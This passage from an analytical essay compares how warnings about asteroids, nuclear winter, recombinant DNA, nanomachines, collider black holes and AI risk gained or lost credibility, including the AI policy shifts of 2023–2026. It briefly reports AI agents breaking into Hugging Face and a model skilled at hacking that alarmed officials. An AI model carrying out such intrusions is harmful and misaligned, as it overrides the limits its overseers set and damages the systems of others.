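**Evidence or capability.** None of the four warnings gained standing until specialists had something new to consider, though for nuclear winter this was a calculation that other scientists soon revised. So this explanation can't be ruled out, but it doesn't account well for the timing. Astronomers' estimates had barely changed by the time officials took notice, and concern about nuclear winter faded while models still showed severe cooling.

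A **focusing event** is not necessary for a warning to be treated as credible. Paul Berg and his colleagues stopped experiments around the world without an accident to point to, and warnings of nuclear winter reached Congress without a nuclear war. The comet that hit Jupiter suggests that a focusing event is not sufficient either.

**Respected converts** are not necessary either for a warning to be treated as credible. Carl Sagan was famous and Fletcher Watson was eminent, but neither had changed sides. Berg and Geoffrey Hinton had changed sides and were warning about their own work, and their warnings did get a quick hearing.

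Only the AI warning had donors' money and institutes to sustain it long before most scientists took it seriously. The other three warnings gained credibility without such help, unless one counts the publicity campaign for nuclear winter.

The interests row is the hardest to mark, because somebody gains or loses from every warning. Both superpowers interpreted nuclear winter to suit policies they already had, but biologists in 1974 restricted research they wanted to do. An analyst who can pick the relevant interest after the event can explain anything, so an explanation based on interests is only worth testing if it specifies a group and a date.

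**Remedy.** Government responses matched the proposed remedy more closely than any other row in the comparison. Telescopes and laboratory rules were inexpensive, whereas Sagan's target required scrapping nearly all of the world's nuclear warheads. With AI, officials adopted testing and reporting but resisted liability and pauses. The remedy cannot explain why a warning received attention, however, because nuclear winter received plenty even though no one in power would accept its remedy.

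**Fiction.** Stories about machines in control existed in 1872, 1965 and 2009, both when scientists took the idea seriously and when they didn't, so the presence of such stories can't explain why scientists' views changed. Fiction can also work against a warning, as it did when the AAAI panel grouped the fear of losing control with science fiction.

### Did ChatGPT change minds, or change who was heard?

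The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 count against the explanation that ChatGPT, which came out between them, convinced researchers that AI might cause a catastrophe. If it had, their estimates of that risk should have risen, but the median did not change and the mean fell.

The survey was able to detect a change of mind, since it detected a large one about capability. Grace and colleagues report that the expected date for machines to beat people at every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. In the next survey it jumped to 2047, and the date for automating every occupation came forward by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. Of the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later. They had clearly noticed the progress, but on the whole they didn't conclude that it made disaster more likely. The idea that ChatGPT spread the fear of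 catastrophe through the profession therefore fails its hoop test, at least up to October 2023.

If ChatGPT changed who was listened to, press and government attention should have risen while researchers' estimates stayed the same. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* reports that AI hardly figured in newspaper articles using the word "apocalypse" up to 2015, but in 2023 it appeared in more of them than nuclear weapons did, for the first time. A University of Nottingham blog post describes a search of a news database on 8 June 2023 that found over 2,000 articles on AI and existential risk, but without an earlier count this doesn't show that coverage grew. Governments also came to take the warnings more seriously that year, between a White House briefing in March where they met with laughter and the Bletchley Declaration in November.

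The second hypothesis fits the events much better, but ChatGPT may not explain the whole change. The reporters who laughed had been able to use it for four months. Between the laughter and the declaration, Hinton left Google and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. This order of events suggests that ChatGPT made many people want to read about AI, and that people newly convinced of the danger then gave journalists and ministers someone to quote. Advances in capability still contributed, because Hinton spoke out after deciding that general AI would come sooner than he had thought.

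Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* instead attributes the talk of AI risk to two communities, effective altruism and the "rationality" movement that grew up around forums such as LessWrong. Those communities had been active for over a decade, so they can't explain why the alarm came in 2023, but they may well explain its content. Without them, a public newly nervous about AI might have heard far more about surveillance and far less about extinction.

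### The dip of 2024 and 2025

Advances in AI capability cannot alone explain how credible the warning seemed, because it lost credibility in Washington even as models improved.

A subtler version would be that capability grew in a reassuring way. David Sacks argued this in August 2025, when he said that no single model had pulled ahead of the rest. But Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order seven months earlier, so Sacks's argument is unlikely to have caused that decision.

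If the warning lost standing because people learned that AI was safer than they had feared, it should have lost standing in Brussels and Sacramento as well as in Washington. If it lost standing because governments began serving different interests, the loss should have occurred mainly where power changed hands. The record fits the second explanation better. Bareis and colleagues note that Yoshua Bengio became chair of one of the European Commission's working groups on AI in October 2024, in the middle of the dip. Europe's binding duties took effect the following August, and California passed SB 53 that September. Washington reversed course on the new president's first day, and Britain renamed its institute after electing a new government.

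France is an exception to the pattern, because Emmanuel Macron was president throughout and his government still dropped the word "safety" from its summit's name. Competition for investment probably had some of the effect there that elections had elsewhere.

California also offers the closest thing to an experiment in this history. Gavin Newsom vetoed one bill in September 2024, before the presidential election, and signed a lighter one exactly a year later. The governor and the industry were the same, but the remedy was different. AI had also advanced in that year, so the comparison is far from clean, but it favours the explanation based on remedies.

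Without the results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey, nobody can say whether researchers' estimates dipped when Washington's interest did.

Warnings regained credibility in 2026, which is evidence that interests are not the full explanation. The same president, with the same allies, was in office when his officials became alarmed about Mythos that April. The difference was that a model had become skilled at hacking, and in July there was an actual break-in. Interests explain the loss of credibility in Washington better than the recovery, while capability explains the recovery better than the loss.

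### Self-replicating nanomachines

Warnings about asteroids, nuclear winter and recombinant DNA all got a serious hearing, at least for a while. Comparing only these three could make any feature they share look like the cause of their success, so a fair test must also include warnings that failed.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If the copying got out of control, they might consume the living world and leave what people came to call grey goo. He and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the public for the benefits and the danger. Drexler later proposed that advanced AI might take the form of many separate services.

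*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) traces the idea of nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005 through 16 interviews, 52 issues of Foresight's newsletter, 262 items from *Science*, 327 news stories and 12 congressional hearings. In the early years, most of the news coverage was about futurists and popular culture, and much of it was reviews of science fiction. Scientists who had heard of nanotechnology also thought it was science fiction. During the 1990s, chemists and physicists began applying the word to any work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across, which included much of what they were already doing. Biomedicine's budget was growing while theirs stood still, and nanotechnology was a way to interest Congress. In January 2000 President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative, and public funding in America and Europe rose tenfold in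 five years.

Three months after the announcement, Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that nanotechnology and other new technologies might wipe out humanity. Michael Crichton later published *Prey*, a bestseller about an escaped swarm of nanomachines. A biophysicist told *Science* that researchers had to separate themselves from "the lunatic fringe". People from Foresight testified at a congressional hearing in April 2003, but none attended the initiative's large workshop on social effects that December.

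The best-known exchange appeared the same month in a chemists' magazine, where Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced four open letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Their argument went as follows:

1. Smalley had said that an assembler would need fingers to hold each atom, and that such fingers would be too fat and too sticky to work.
2. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. Assemblers would bring reactive molecules together, as the enzymes in living cells do.
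3. Smalley answered that the enzymes we know of work in water, and that nothing working in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon.
4. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would push molecules together in exactly the right place.
5. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that controlling it takes something very like an enzyme.

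Drexler and Smalley had a real scientific disagreement, but their letters also dealt with fear. Drexler suggested that Smalley was worried about research funding. Smalley described schoolchildren who believed in nanobots and wrote, "You and people around you have scared our children."

Chemistry can't explain the timing of Smalley's objections. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991, credited it with starting his own interest in the field, and spoken at Foresight's conferences in 1995 and 1997. The laws of chemistry were the same then, but after 2000 his field had a great deal of money to lose. Drexler (2004) gives this explanation himself in *Nanotechnology*, blaming a funding coalition that feared public concern. He isn't neutral, but the dates support his account. The New Atlantis (2004) added that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. That is probably too generous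 to him, because Smalley's last objection included a request for a list of reactions that would work, and the exchange ended without one.

Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, also treat the magazine as a participant. They use the term "para-scientific media" for publications that are close to scientific journals but also address other audiences. In their account, both men used the magazine for boundary-work, and its staff used the two men to reduce many uncertainties to a contest between two people. This helps explain why a dispute with many possible positions is remembered as having two. Something similar happens when broadcasters put an AI "doomer" opposite a sceptic.

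Judged by the seven explanations, the nanomachine warning had a lot in its favour. Fiction had prepared the public as thoroughly as it ever does, with a first printing of more than one and a half million copies of *Prey*. The warning had an institute, conferences and prize money, and Foresight published safety guidelines in 2000 that would have cost governments very little. This was not enough, because nobody had built an assembler that people could see working, and the warning's most eminent admirer had become an opponent. AI researchers had comparable reasons to protect their funding in 2015, but their machines had begun to work.

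### Black holes from particle colliders

The other failure concerns the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the physics laboratory CERN built near Geneva to smash protons together. Critics feared that it might make a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth.

Johnson's legal study *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the argument that colliders were safe from black holes changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists found that, on certain assumptions, the LHC could. CERN answered in a 2003 report that any black hole would evaporate at once by emitting Hawking radiation. A year later William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory behind this radiation, questioned that theory. Johnson wrote in a longer study, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), that most physicists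 still seemed to think the theory sound, but that Unruh's doubts made it a weaker basis for a promise of safety.

CERN's next review, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues' *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), relied mainly on cosmic rays, particles that reach the Earth from space:

1. Cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times since it formed.
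2. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would see about 10¹⁷ collisions in its working life, so nature has already run the whole experiment on Earth about 100,000 times.
3. There is a gap in this reasoning. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the planet, whereas one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay.
4. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If such black holes grew quickly, they would have destroyed those stars long ago, and the stars are still there.
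5. If they grow slowly, the Earth has billions of years.

Johnson doubts that outsiders could get a neutral opinion on the LHC's safety, because about half of the world's particle physicists do research at CERN and the rest know them. He also thinks that a string of confident conclusions, each with a new argument, looks like research aimed at a fixed result. John Ellis, first author on the 2008 review, told an interviewer that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", though he added that the public had a right to see the safety arguments. Johnson says that none of this means the LHC is dangerous.

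*Probing the Improbable* (2008), by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, raises a more general difficulty: a tiny probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a mistake. If the real risk given a mistake is one in ten thousand, the possible mistake alone adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate. They point out that CERN's case had several layers for this reason. If black holes do not evaporate, an argument about their electric charge applies, and if that fails too, a third argument rests on the survival of stars.

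The courts did not settle whether the colliders were safe. Walter Wagner, a physics teacher, sued to stop an earlier American collider in 1999 and then the LHC in 2008. Physics World reports that the Californian courts dismissed the 1999 case because they had no jurisdiction over a laboratory in New York. MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) says the actions against the LHC failed for reasons other than safety.

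A focusing event seems to help a warning only if people can recognise in it the thing they were warned about, as they could when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Within weeks of the LHC collider's launch in 2008, a faulty connection damaged 53 of its magnet units and released six tons of helium into the tunnel. The accident did not make the warning about the collider respectable, presumably because a helium leak did not resemble the small black hole people feared.

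*ALICE and the Apocalypse* lists films and a bestselling novel that played on fears of particle accelerators, but this fiction did not make the warning credible either.

It is harder to tell whether evidence or interests defeated the warning. Physicists had an enormous interest in running the LHC, and they also had a good argument. Both explanations predict that CERN would publish reassurance and improve it under criticism, so the changing reports don't settle the matter for Johnson or for CERN. The white dwarfs are better evidence, because astronomers with no stake in the LHC can observe them. The LHC then ran for years without incident. Ellis's colleagues had spent "months" away from their research calculating what such black holes would do, according to another Physics World article. They thought the warning was wrong but answered it in detail, so a warning can have very low standing among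 specialists without being fringe in the strict sense.

### Is scepticism about AI a form of science denial?

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Roman Yampolskiy rejects the argument that people shouldn't worry about superintelligent AI because they don't worry about black holes appearing near the Earth. He is right to reject the comparison. Physicists at CERN did look into black holes and ruled out the danger by calculation, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI.

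He compares sceptics with people who deny climate change or evolution, and with the tobacco companies. He sorts them into people without expertise, AI experts with the wrong expertise, professional sceptics, people who have not read the literature, people who have met only weak versions of the argument, and people with a conflict of interest or a bias. He recommends countermeasures, chiefly education, and passes on suggestions from the risk researcher Seth Baum, which include making it harmful to a person's reputation to spread misinformation about superintelligence. In a longer survey, also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, he and Vemir Ambartsoumean classify objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved".

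Some of this can be tested and is partly right. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. The conflict of interest is also real, though it doesn't explain why some company heads signed the statement on extinction.

Yampolskiy explains only the sceptics this way, but every category on his list also includes believers. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were not AI researchers, Hinton's expertise does not extend to weapons or government, and safety researchers depend on the warning for their salaries. Under the rule of symmetry, causes that operate on both sides can't explain why one side is mistaken. Yampolskiy also doubts that an intelligent person could read the strongest work on AI risk and still reject it. That view doesn't account for sceptics such as David Thorstad, who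 knows the arguments and disputes them.

Yampolskiy could fairly answer that he is an advocate, not a sociologist, and that a doctor who studies why some parents refuse vaccines need not study in the same terms why others accept them. But the doctor can point to trials, and climate scientists can point to measured temperatures. This agreed evidence makes "denial" the right word. Yampolskiy himself concedes that the evidence about future superintelligence is weaker and that nobody can yet test such systems, so he prefers to call doubts about them scepticism. He is also inconsistent about consensus, because he defines denial as contradicting a scientific consensus but dismisses the opinion of most AI researchers by saying that nobody can vote on the truth. His list offers reasonable guesses about why particular people are unconvinced, but the comparison with climate denial assumes what sceptics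 dispute.

### What four cases cannot prove

Seven factors, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, but there are only six cases to compare, the four in the table plus nanomachines and colliders. Many different rules would fit so few cases equally well, including rules about factors that are not in the table. For example, Berg and his co-signers could stop the dangerous experiments themselves, while nobody who warned about asteroids had such control over the danger. That difference may matter more than whether Berg was a convert.

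The cases are connected, so a resemblance between two of them may mean that the same cause was at work twice, or only that one group copied another. The scientists who modeled nuclear winter had used similar tools to study the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and AI researchers met at Asilomar because biologists had met there.

Hindsight affects the marks as well. It is easy to call a remedy "adoptable" because a government later adopted it, but then the finding that adoptable remedies succeed is circular. Judging each remedy by the cost and powers that people said at the time it would require reduces this problem but does not remove it. A better study would have two people independently mark each factor from documents written before the outcome. It would also draw its cases from a list of all the warnings of a period, including forgotten ones.

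The outcomes also depend on when the comparison is made. In 1986, when three federal agencies were paying for research on nuclear winter, the same table would have listed it among the successes and asteroid impact among the failures.
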